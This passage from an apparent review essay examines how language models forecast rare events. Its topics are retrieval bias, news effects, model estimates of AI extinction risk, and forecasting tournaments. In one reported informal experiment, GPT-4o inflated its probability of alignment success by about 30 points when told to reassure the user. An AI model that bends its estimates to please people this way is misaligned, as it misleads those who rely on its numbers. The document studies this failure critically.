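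Similarity determines the second step by design. A separate program turns each text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The system then compares two lists, **a** and **b**, by the cosine of the angle between them:

> similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (length of **a** × length of **b**)

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, the first for how much a text is about electricity and the second for how much it is about shared software. The blackout question might be (3, 1), the story of the squirrel in the transformer (4, 0) and the story of the hospitals with the tainted update (0, 4). The squirrel story would score 0.95 and the hospital story 0.32, so the system would retrieve the squirrel story first. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and capture meaning as well as wording, so the gap between the scores would probably be smaller.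 But the score still measures similarity of topic, and a text on a similar topic may not bear on the causes of a blackout.

The other steps can preserve this bias. A model that writes queries from the question will tend to search for electricity and hackers. The relevance filter could remove the article about the squirrel, but it can easily accept any article on the same topic as relevant. Earlier relevance ratings can also influence later ones, as Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*. If a system rates articles one after another in the same conversation, an article might therefore pass or fail because of the articles rated before it.

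Taking the median of the five forecasts doesn't help much either. It reduces the effect of random variation between them, but all five use the same summaries, so if a misleading article raises every forecast by ten points, the median also rises by ten points.

Surface similarity affects which past cases a search finds, just as it affects which ones people remember. A language model may be good at recognising structural parallels, but it can't use one that the search never finds.

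### When news changes the subject

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets each. They used the question itself as the search query. Averaged over the four models, the share of correct yes-or-no answers was:

| Field (25 questions each) | Without news | With news |
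|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| **All** | **64%** | **62%** |

Each field has 25 questions, so one question changes a model's score by four percentage points, and a ten-point change means two or three questions. Averaging across models doesn't make up for the small number of questions, because every model answered the same ones. The table is therefore weak evidence that news helps in finance and hurts in technology. The averages also don't show that GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did at least as well with news as without it in every field, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% in entertainment.

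Karkar and Chopra also give Brier scores, but these are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news and had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in "no" where the scoring assumed a probability of "yes".

A search can make a forecast worse by returning irrelevant articles. One question was whether "MATS applications" would open in March. Without news, the models' example response treated MATS as an academic programme that usually opens applications in that month, and correctly answered yes. The search returned snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. With these in the prompt, the response treated the question as being about trade show registration, which happens months earlier, and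 answered no.

In two other cases, the news was about the right subject. One question was whether American tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. A model changed its answer from no to yes after reading headlines suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%. Another model made a similar mistake on whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a particular day, after reading that it was close to 6,000. Both sets of headlines were real evidence and should have raised the estimates somewhat, so the mistake, if there was one, was in how much the models raised them.

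### What neutral articles do

Measuring that mistake requires a comparison with text that has no message. Lu and Zhang ran such a comparison on 500 questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. They first measured the noise floor by running each system twice with nothing changed. For the basic version, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of forecasts crossed from one side of 50% to the other.

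They then added *placebo text*, five articles per question that covered the topic in a balanced way, to separate the effect of adding text from the effect of what it says. The articles raised the average forecast by 0.036 in the basic system, by 0.070 in a version told to pay attention to base rates, and by 0.029 in a system built on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Neutral articles therefore probably do raise these models' forecasts, even though the rises are similar in size to the noise floor of 0.06. The noise floor ignores the direction of changes, whereas random rises and falls would mostly cancel out in an average over 500 questions.

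The articles may not have been neutral evidence of how likely the events were. Only 15% of the events happened. An article that gives equal space to the arguments for and against an unlikely event suggests that they are about equally strong, which would be a reason to move the estimate towards 50%. For example, a balanced article about a nationwide blackout would be misleading if the right probability is 1%.

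Ordinary news had a larger effect. The mean forecast was 0.20 when no documents were available and 0.46 when there were three to five. The number of documents depended on what the search found, however, and events that are about to happen probably attract more coverage. Comparing the same 500 questions with and without the search avoids this problem:

| | Mean forecast | Brier score | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
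|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 0.33 | 0.159 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 0.49 | 0.250 | 72% |
| Llama-based model, no news | 0.42 | 0.192 | 72% |
| Llama-based model, news | 0.48 | 0.226 | 75% |

The last column is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that did not. It rose slightly for both models with news, so the news contained useful information. But the forecasts also rose overall, when they were already far above the true rate of 15%. With news, the Qwen system's Brier score was no better than if it had answered 50% to every question.

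Part of the rise seems to come from putting many documents in one prompt. When Lu and Zhang instead took the median of separate forecasts, one for each document and one with no documents, the Qwen system's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. The version that emphasised base rates and kept at most five documents scored 0.184. Both were still worse than the basic system without news, which scored 0.159.

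Lu and Zhang also found larger shifts from articles that were closer in wording to the question. This is consistent with an effect of surface similarity, but the articles were fabricated to support a particular answer. An article that closely matches the question may also address it more directly, and so deserve more weight. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary how closely a report's wording matches the question while keeping its content the same.

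These results are hard to apply to a rare event, for the same reason as the results on anchors. News raised the Qwen system's mean forecast from 33% to 49%. Adding the same 16 percentage points to a 1% estimate would give 17%. But the rise also roughly doubled the odds, and doubling the odds of a 1% estimate would give only about 2%.

### The same test on current models

The closest test on recent models is *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which used models from five companies, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on questions about share prices and prediction markets. In one control experiment, Zhang and Stadie placed a genuine article from the same period, which the system had not retrieved, above the rest of the news and counted how often the decision changed. A decision counted as changed if the probability crossed 50% for prediction markets, or if the forecast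 switched between up, down and too small to act on for shares.

| | No new article | Genuine article added |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | 7% | 17% |
| Share prices | 18% | 22% |

The article had an effect well above the noise floor on prediction markets, but the difference on share prices was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is also rough because the two columns come from partly different sets of questions and runs.

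These figures don't show a bias towards surface similarity. The added article was real news and may have justified a change, and Zhang and Stadie did not test balanced articles like Lu and Zhang's. Counting only the forecasts that crossed 50% also reveals little about estimates far from 50%, since a rise from 1% to 4% would not appear in the table. In both studies, fabricated news moved forecasts much more than genuine or neutral articles did.

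### When news is evidence

On-topic news often should change a forecast, and models do respond to evidence. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang asked models how likely a statement about an everyday scene was, then gave them a sentence that made it more or less likely. For example, a water-splashing festival nearby makes it less likely that wet ground is due to rain. In all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the estimates moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller when the sentence began "Someone said that". A forecaster should usually trust hearsay less, but in some models this wording also made shifts in the wrong direction more common. Jhang's data specified the correct direction of each shift but not its correct size.

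Models can also respond too little to news. Yuan and colleagues compared small models with human forecasters on 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, and found that the models' forecasts often moved in the right direction but not far enough. They chose each news item because its text resembled a human forecaster's comment. If some of these items merely resembled the news that had changed people's minds, ignoring them was sensible.

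By Bayes' rule, some on-topic news is hardly better evidence than the squirrel. Newspapers regularly warn about cyberattacks on power grids, and would do so whether or not an attack was coming, so another warning is almost no evidence. A report that investigators had found the same intruder in the control systems of all three American grids would be very strong evidence. A search for similar text could rank the warning and the report about equally.

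Repetition makes this worse. Suppose one report justifies multiplying the odds of a blackout by 1.5, which raises an estimate of 1% to about 1.5%. If five newspapers carry the same report and the model treats each as independent evidence, the estimate rises to about 7%. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) therefore merges near-duplicate articles before a model reads them, but this can miss articles that describe the same leaked memo in different words.

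Whether news improves forecasts depends on what the search finds. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) let nine open models search Reddit posts written before each forecast date. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179, but made forecasts worse where Reddit contained only speculation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.085 when the model directs its own search and 0.116 without search. Its weakest search method did about as well as no search.

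Ye and colleagues selected questions for which Reddit contained strong evidence of what later happened, which favours searching. But a search about an unprecedented event is likely to find plenty of speculation and few facts. *ForecastGym* is also a poor guide to such events because it leaves out questions that the market prices below 10%.

### Searching for causes

Bad retrieval can harm a forecast by omitting relevant information as well as by adding irrelevant text. Tao and colleagues recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions, and gave the same results to four models after the outcomes were known. The services returned largely different pages. Switching between them changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where the models did much worse than the market, missing public information accounted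 for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did.

A system can plan its searches to depend less on the question's wording. In *ForecastGym*, the system uses one query to find how often similar events occur and another to find reasons why the likely outcome might not happen. The second query could be useful for the blackout, since stories about attacks on the grid are easier to find than explanations of why one failure would not spread. To use the first, the system still has to decide which events are similar.

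*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) goes further and has the system build a quantitative model of the question before it searches. For the blackout, the model might start from the chance that attackers bring down one grid and the chance that the failure spreads to the others. The system would then look for evidence on each, and a search about failures spreading through shared software could find the hospital story. In a test with GPT-5.4 on 37 events, building the model first took about 12 searches per question and gave a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 24 searches and a score of 0.088 when the system searched first. With so few events, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but searching first also tended to collect more redundant or irrelevant material.

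## Estimates of catastrophes that have never happened

Few studies have asked models directly about unprecedented catastrophes. The direct evidence consists of one large study of extinction risk from AI, some work on AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a few informal polls and experiments. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war between great powers, so most of the evidence concerns AI.

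### One question put to 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model also gave a 90% interval for its estimate, chose the most likely cause from a list of four, and briefly explained its answer. Kauk ran the prompt five times at every reasoning setting a model offered, without web access. Kauk made all 3,330 calls in November 2026 for about $35.

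| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

The figures for the models are averages over five runs, and single runs varied considerably. The reliability of a single answer was 0.54, meaning that 54% of the variation came from differences between models and settings and the rest from differences between runs. Combined with the 4.6-point spread, this implies that repeated answers from the same model had a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. A gap between one answer of 8% and another of 12% would therefore be very weak evidence of a real difference.

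More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those at $16. Newer models did not give higher or lower estimates than older ones, but they agreed with each other more closely. More reasoning barely changed the average estimate. The upper end of the interval was 2.7 points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one. The averages therefore provide no evidence that thinking longer about the causes changes the estimate, though estimates could have risen in some models and fallen in others.

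Kauk used only one wording of the prompt, which added a list from a separate paper to the survey question. The list described the four possible causes with examples, including bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI systems that seek power. Support theory predicts that listing the ways an event could happen raises its estimated probability, so the models might have answered less than 10% without the list.

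### Agreeing with experts without following the causes

Language models are an attractive substitute for expert panels because panels are slow. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests models as panellists, cites an American risk assessment of five nuclear plants that took several hundred experts multiple years.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates from language models simulating experts with those from human experts for the parts of a ransomware risk model. The language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. But for some parts of the risk model, the language models estimated that an AI able to do a harder task would help attackers less than one able to do an easier task. The human experts' risk estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, as one would expect.

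A model can give estimates that look like an expert's but don't follow a variable the outcome depends on. The researchers found this mistake only because they asked about several levels of difficulty. Kauk asked a single question, which could not have revealed a similar mistake.

### Reassurance, menus and earlier conversation

In a small informal experiment posted online, a user asked GPT-4o for the probability that someone will solve AI alignment before 2040. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The user told the model to write out its reasoning and said its audience was either a researcher or a policy-maker. In half the prompts, the user added that the model was trying to reassure this person. The user ran each of the four versions eight times, in separate conversations.

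Asking for reassurance raised the estimated probability by nearly 30 percentage points for both audiences, while changing the audience made little difference. When the user repeated the question in the same conversation, the estimates drifted down in the versions that asked for reassurance and up in the others, perhaps because the model treated the repetition as a sign that the user wanted a different answer.

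The experiment covers one older model and one question, and the write-up doesn't report how much the eight answers varied. The prompt also didn't define solving alignment, so the model could have reassured people by choosing an easier definition. Still, 30 points is a large difference, and the most likely explanation is that the model followed its instruction to reassure someone by giving a higher probability of success. This failure is different from being misled by surface similarity, but it would also mislead anyone who read only the final number.

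The answer options also affect models' estimates. In Opper's *Total human annihilation in next 100 years*, an informal poll by a software company, six models had to choose between 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Four chose 25% and two chose 0%. GPT-5.4 rejected 0% as not credible and 50% or more as too pessimistic, which left 25%. A model that would otherwise have said 5% had no good option. When Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity* also offered 3% and 10%, five of six models chose 10%, including GPT-5.4. That question was only about AI, so the two answers are consistent, but the first reflects the available options more than the risk.

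A third poll, Opper's *What is your p(doom)*, asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment by superintelligent AI, with humans becoming something like its pet cats. Three of five models chose 26–50%, well above nearly all of the estimates in Kauk's study, which also counted disempowerment. The comparison to pet cats may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But the two studies used different models, Opper's answers were ranges, and a model could have read Opper's question as assuming that superintelligent AI will exist.

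Earlier conversation may also affect whether a model gives an estimate. An older anecdote, *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, describes a long session in which Anthropic's Claude gave that range for existential risk. When the user started a new session with an excerpt from the first, Claude would not give a number.

### Percentages and odds

The most dramatic effect of question format comes from people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks, and it also surveyed 912 college graduates. It first asked them for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed the same group ten events with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) or a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answers were:

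| By 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | First answer ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The same members of the public gave answers several hundred thousand times lower in the second format than in the first. The first column looks reasonable by itself, since the public's 5% for human extinction was between the 1% given by superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and the 6% given by experts.

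The institute changed two things at once, so the result doesn't separate the effect of using odds from the effect of the examples. Karger, the institute's research director, discusses this in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He describes later work that removed the lowest examples from the list, after which several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have used the examples as anchors, or they may have meant "as unlikely as anything here".

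Many people probably start with a rough feeling, such as "very unlikely", and then look for a number to express it, which might be 2% on a percentage scale. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them.

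The lower figures aren't necessarily better. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The full estimate also has to cover the case where it isn't:

> P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes 1 in 100,000 to the overall risk, which is 300 times the original estimate. Few arguments about the next 75 years are 99.9% certain to be sound.

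Nobody seems to have compared percentages and odds in language models. Kauk asked only for a number between 0 and 1. The effect could be large in models, because people tend to write about elections in percentages and about lotteries and lightning in odds. Asking for "1 in X" might therefore make a model's answer more like the numbers in texts about lotteries, which would be an effect of surface similarity alone. A test would need four prompts, asking for percentages and for odds, each with and without the examples.

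### Remembering an estimate

There is no observed frequency for human extinction caused by AI, but many people have published estimates of its probability. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the researcher survey, the median answer to each of the three versions of the extinction question was 5% or 10% in 2023. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects several other estimates. Metaculus users put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord put extinction at one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. Leaders of AI companies have mentioned 10–25%.

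A model that answers 10% could be repeating any of these, averaging them, or picking a round number. It would not be repeating the survey's median for Kauk's exact question, which was 5%. In Kauk's study, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar. This word count doesn't show how many estimates relied on such sources, because a model can mention experts to disagree with them, or rely on a remembered figure without mentioning it.

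Memorized answers complicate every test described so far. If a model has learned "about 10%" as the answer to this question, it may repeat that figure even when the question is reworded or accompanied by irrelevant numbers or stories about squirrels. A stable answer to this question is therefore weaker evidence of good reasoning than a stable answer about a catastrophe that nobody has written about.

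Repeating an expert's estimate can be sensible, and a person who knew little about AI might do the same. But it means that 241 models don't provide 241 opinions. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, then *n* estimates of equal quality are worth only this many independent ones:

> *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of the 241 models had a correlation of 0.5, together they would be worth about two independent models. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because that would require knowing the right answer.

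Telling a language model not to repeat other people's estimates is a weak safeguard. In one poll, Opper instructed 50 language models to build their own mathematical models of AI risk without using published estimates as inputs. But the instruction doesn't remove those estimates from a language model, which may choose inputs that reproduce a familiar result. Similar instructions to ignore an anchor failed with GPT models from 2024.

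A better check is to change a cause and see whether the estimate follows. Suppose a researcher asks for the probability of AI extinction by 2100 in three separate conversations, two of which include an extra supposition. Three models might answer as follows (all figures invented):

| Supposition | Model that repeats a figure | Model that follows wording | Model that follows causes |
|---|---|---|---|
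| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A treaty stops all work on more powerful AI until 2090 | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| A treaty stops all sales of AI-generated music until 2090 | 10% | 4% | 10% |

The music treaty is necessary because a model could lower its estimate whenever a prompt mentions AI and treaties. Each prompt would need many runs because the noise floor is about 4 points.

The third model could still have memorized the 10% and reasoned only about the adjustment. To test this, the researcher could ask for the parts of the estimate in new conversations that don't mention extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four components for which no expert estimates seem to exist, so there should be less for a model to repeat. If the parts multiply to 1% but the model answers 10% when asked directly, it didn't get the 10% by combining those parts. Kauk suggests training a model without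 the published estimates to see whether it gives the same answer. That test would be more decisive, but very expensive for a large model.

### Two AI forecasters and a human

Forecasting systems that search the web can give similar answers to a new question even when there is no well-known estimate to repeat. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) uses the example of whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A group of philanthropists had recently started a project to end such infections.

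A system from the company FutureSearch gave an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question, so the ambiguity made a bigger difference than the choice of AI.

FutureSearch's system gave four reasons for its low estimate. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines had failed. The project's plan was to bring products to market in five to seven years or more, which left little time for trials and mass use. People might not bother with a daily nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. And the country doesn't routinely measure how many colds people get, so it would be hard to show that they had halved. All four are causes of success or failure, and none depends on mere resemblance to an earlier project.

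But the reasons don't determine the number. The system presented them as requirements that must all be met. If each has a 51% chance given the ones before it, the product is about 7%. At 40% each it is 2.6%, and at 60% it is 13%. Someone could accept the whole argument and reasonably give any of these answers, so something else must explain why 7% and 8.8% are so close.

One possibility is that both systems are good at this. Their makers report beating prediction markets by wide margins, and FutureSearch also reports beating the stock market, but those successes were on questions with much earlier deadlines. Another possibility is that the systems share inputs. Alexander notes that AI forecasters usually run on a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude, so these two may have used the same model, or models trained on much the same data. They could also have found the same articles about the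 project. With an error correlation of 0.8, two forecasts give only as much information as 1.1 independent ones. The human forecaster was a more independent check, but may have read the same news.

All three may also tend to give between 5% and 10% to any ambitious technical project with a distant deadline, in which case they would agree whether or not the figure was right for colds. Their agreement does make it less likely that 7% was a random slip or came from an unusual reading of the question. To test whether the forecasts depend on the causes, Alexander could ask again, supposing that a nasal spray against most cold viruses has already passed its final trials. An answer that stayed near 7% would then be hard to defend.

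## What forecasting tournaments show about events without precedent

Nobody will know until 2040 whether 7% was a good estimate for the colds question. Tournaments mostly use questions that resolve much sooner, so the organisers can score the forecasts. AI systems now do very well in these tournaments.

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournament series, a team of the ten best AI systems competes against ten professional forecasters. In summer 2026 the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20.03 points, which Metaculus found highly significant (p = 0.00001).

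For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

> score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

An average of −20.03 means that where the professionals gave 70% to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%. The bots' scores over the six seasons were:

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
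|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Individual professionals are still slightly ahead, since four of the ten beat every single bot in the summer.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another test, ForecastBench, and announced a similar result in July 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the leading system, from Cassi AI (p = 0.41). The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16). These results do not establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a statistical test can fail to detect a real difference.

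The human forecasts also date from July 2024, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. It warns that this becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their estimates, when they would normally discuss and revise them. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

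### What the questions are like

In FutureEval's spring 2026 season, Metaculus gave bots an hour and a half and professionals three days to answer each question, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The 297 scored questions all resolved between January and May, so forecasters never had to predict more than about five months ahead. The questions ranged from elections and sport to pandemics and nuclear risks. Typical ones were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Of the yes-or-no questions, 67% resolved no.

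Most of the published examples have close precedents. For example, OpenAI had never gone public, but many other companies had. The closest to a new kind of event is the question of whether Anthropic would be a "designated supply chain risk" on 1 May 2026, which resolved yes. A forecaster could hardly have looked up how often AI companies receive that designation. But if the designation was already in force when the question opened, a forecaster could have gotten the answer right by predicting no change.

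Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which are about whether a figure such as a share price will be higher on a later date than it is now. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) gives their horizons as one week to ten years. Dataset questions need an existing data series, so they can cover a record level but hardly a new kind of event. The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used two samples with 100 questions of each type. In these samples, 14% and 11% of the market questions resolved yes, compared with 44% and 41% of the dataset questions.

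The institute considers market questions the better test because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that the institute's own examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Many market questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. A pseudonymous analyst calculates in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) that half of them were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

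The mix of topics is uneven too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) reproduces a breakdown of 6,402 early ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. Of the 914 from the prediction market Polymarket, 468 were about sport. Nobody seems to have counted how many questions in either tournament concern a new kind of event, but the examples suggest very few do.

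### Do good scores count against surface similarity?

A forecaster that let every irrelevant detail change its estimates would do badly in a tournament. Bots search the news before they answer, so they must read a lot of text that is on topic but uninformative. Since they now roughly match professionals, such text can't be harming their forecasts much more than similar distractions harm people's. In 2025 de Neufville, a forecaster who has since worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later, the results had persuaded de Neufville that the models were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

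This is good evidence against the crude version of the hypothesis, in which models only match words. It is much weaker evidence about unprecedented events, because resemblance to the past is a good guide on familiar questions. The best guide to Tesla's deliveries next quarter is probably its deliveries in recent quarters. Those quarters resemble the next one in name and setting, and the same factories and customers produce the result. Surface weights and structural weights would therefore give nearly the same estimate, so a good score can't show which the bot used. The two estimates differ only when the most similar-looking case has different causes, as with the island electricity company and the four regional grids.

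De Neufville's explanation of the bots' success fits this reply. Bots can quickly do research that would take a person a week, and can ground nearly every part of a forecast in "explicit historical base rates" and detailed analysis. De Neufville thinks their judgement is still generally worse than people's, but also thinks judgement matters less than it once seemed to. Judgement probably matters more when no such base rates exist, but detailed analysis should still help, especially if the event combines familiar parts in a new way.

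Bots can also score fairly well by expecting little to change. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible when two thirds of questions resolve no, but a bot can follow it without knowing anything about causes. Answering 14% to every market question in the first ForecastBench sample would have given a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%.

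Even a serious weakness on unprecedented events might not noticeably affect a tournament result. The professionals answered 99 of the spring questions. If three of those were about unprecedented events, and the bots scored 20 points lower on them than on the rest, the bots' average would fall by only 0.6 points. That is small compared with the uncertainty in the actual result, which had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

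Human forecasters who are about equally accurate on near-term questions can still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but their estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of six. A language model that matched either group's accuracy on the 38 questions could therefore still be badly wrong about extinction.

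### When the future leaves the range of the past

Neither tournament reports its results by novelty, but a few other studies compare familiar futures with unfamiliar ones. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. A forecaster saw how some quantity, such as the load on a computer, had responded to past changes in the factors that drive it, then had to predict the response to one more change. This final change repeated an earlier one in *Replay* tasks and pushed the factors beyond any value in the history in *Novel* tasks.

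Ashok and colleagues measured skill as the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. All forecasters did well on Replay tasks, with skill between 48% and 85%, but on Novel tasks skill fell to between −7% and 50%. Language models were best overall, led by Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The skill of linear regression, which fits a straight line, fell the most, from 49% to −7%. Skill on Novel tasks was higher with more past events and lower when several drivers changed at once.

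A forecaster that had fully learned how the drivers affect the outcome should do equally well on both. But part of the drop may be unavoidable, because the same history can fit several curves that differ only outside its range. Some of the relationships Ashok and colleagues used bend or change slope, and no forecaster could be sure where. The tasks also involve new values of familiar quantities, a milder kind of novelty than a cyberattack that blacks out a continent.

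*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested forecasts of sudden change. It gave 27 models the rising part of simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and asked for a range of possible values up to 210 steps ahead. In each epidemic, a public health measure later made cases fall. The more capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth before a similar drop was linear, the correlation was +0.61, so the drop alone does not explain the worse forecasts. The more capable models recognised exponential growth and extended it too far.

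The pattern also appeared in real data on Covid cases, American house prices before the 2000s crash, and hyperinflation. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for Covid but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise a series of Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were roughly seven million times too high.

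In that case the model named a cause that could end the trend but gave it almost no weight. This is similar to what the surface-similarity hypothesis predicts, but a trend, unlike the squirrel, is real evidence. Hyperinflations and epidemics have many precedents, so the experiment shows trouble with sudden change more than with novelty. Merrill and colleagues published in May 2026, before the strongest current models were released, and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum in most tests. However, in a related test on a strategy game, the pattern was stronger among models that reasoned by default.

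The strategy game also shows how a tournament of yes-or-no questions could miss the problem. At the longest horizon, more capable models gave worse ranges (a correlation of −0.42) but did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games (+0.45). A yes-or-no question, such as whether a treasury will grow, doesn't penalise a model for expecting it to become a thousand times larger. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

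The most relevant evidence on current models comes from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant answer of 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always answered 25% or 75% would be on the wrong side of 50% a quarter of the time. A more worrying finding is that the models applied correct evidence to the wrong case, one of three recurring errors that Wang and colleagues found in the models' research. Choosing a precedent by surface similarity would produce that error, but so would other kinds of carelessness.

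### Why rare events defeat scoring

Suppose a model gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% was right every time, the chance of this is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. So a run of 300 questions without a single yes is only just enough, by the usual statistical standard, to cast doubt on the 1%. The possible results look like this:

| Events that happen, out of 300 | Chance if each has a 1% probability | Chance if each has a 0.1% probability |
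|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 74% |
| One | 15% | 22% |
| Two or more | 80% | 4% |

With 300 questions, seeing none of the events happen is 15 times as likely if each has a 0.1% chance as it is if each has a 1% chance. Seeing exactly one happen is only 1.5 times as likely, so a single occurrence removes most of the evidence for the lower probability. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% equally well would take about 3,000 questions. FutureEval's spring season had 297 scored questions on all subjects, most of them about much likelier events.

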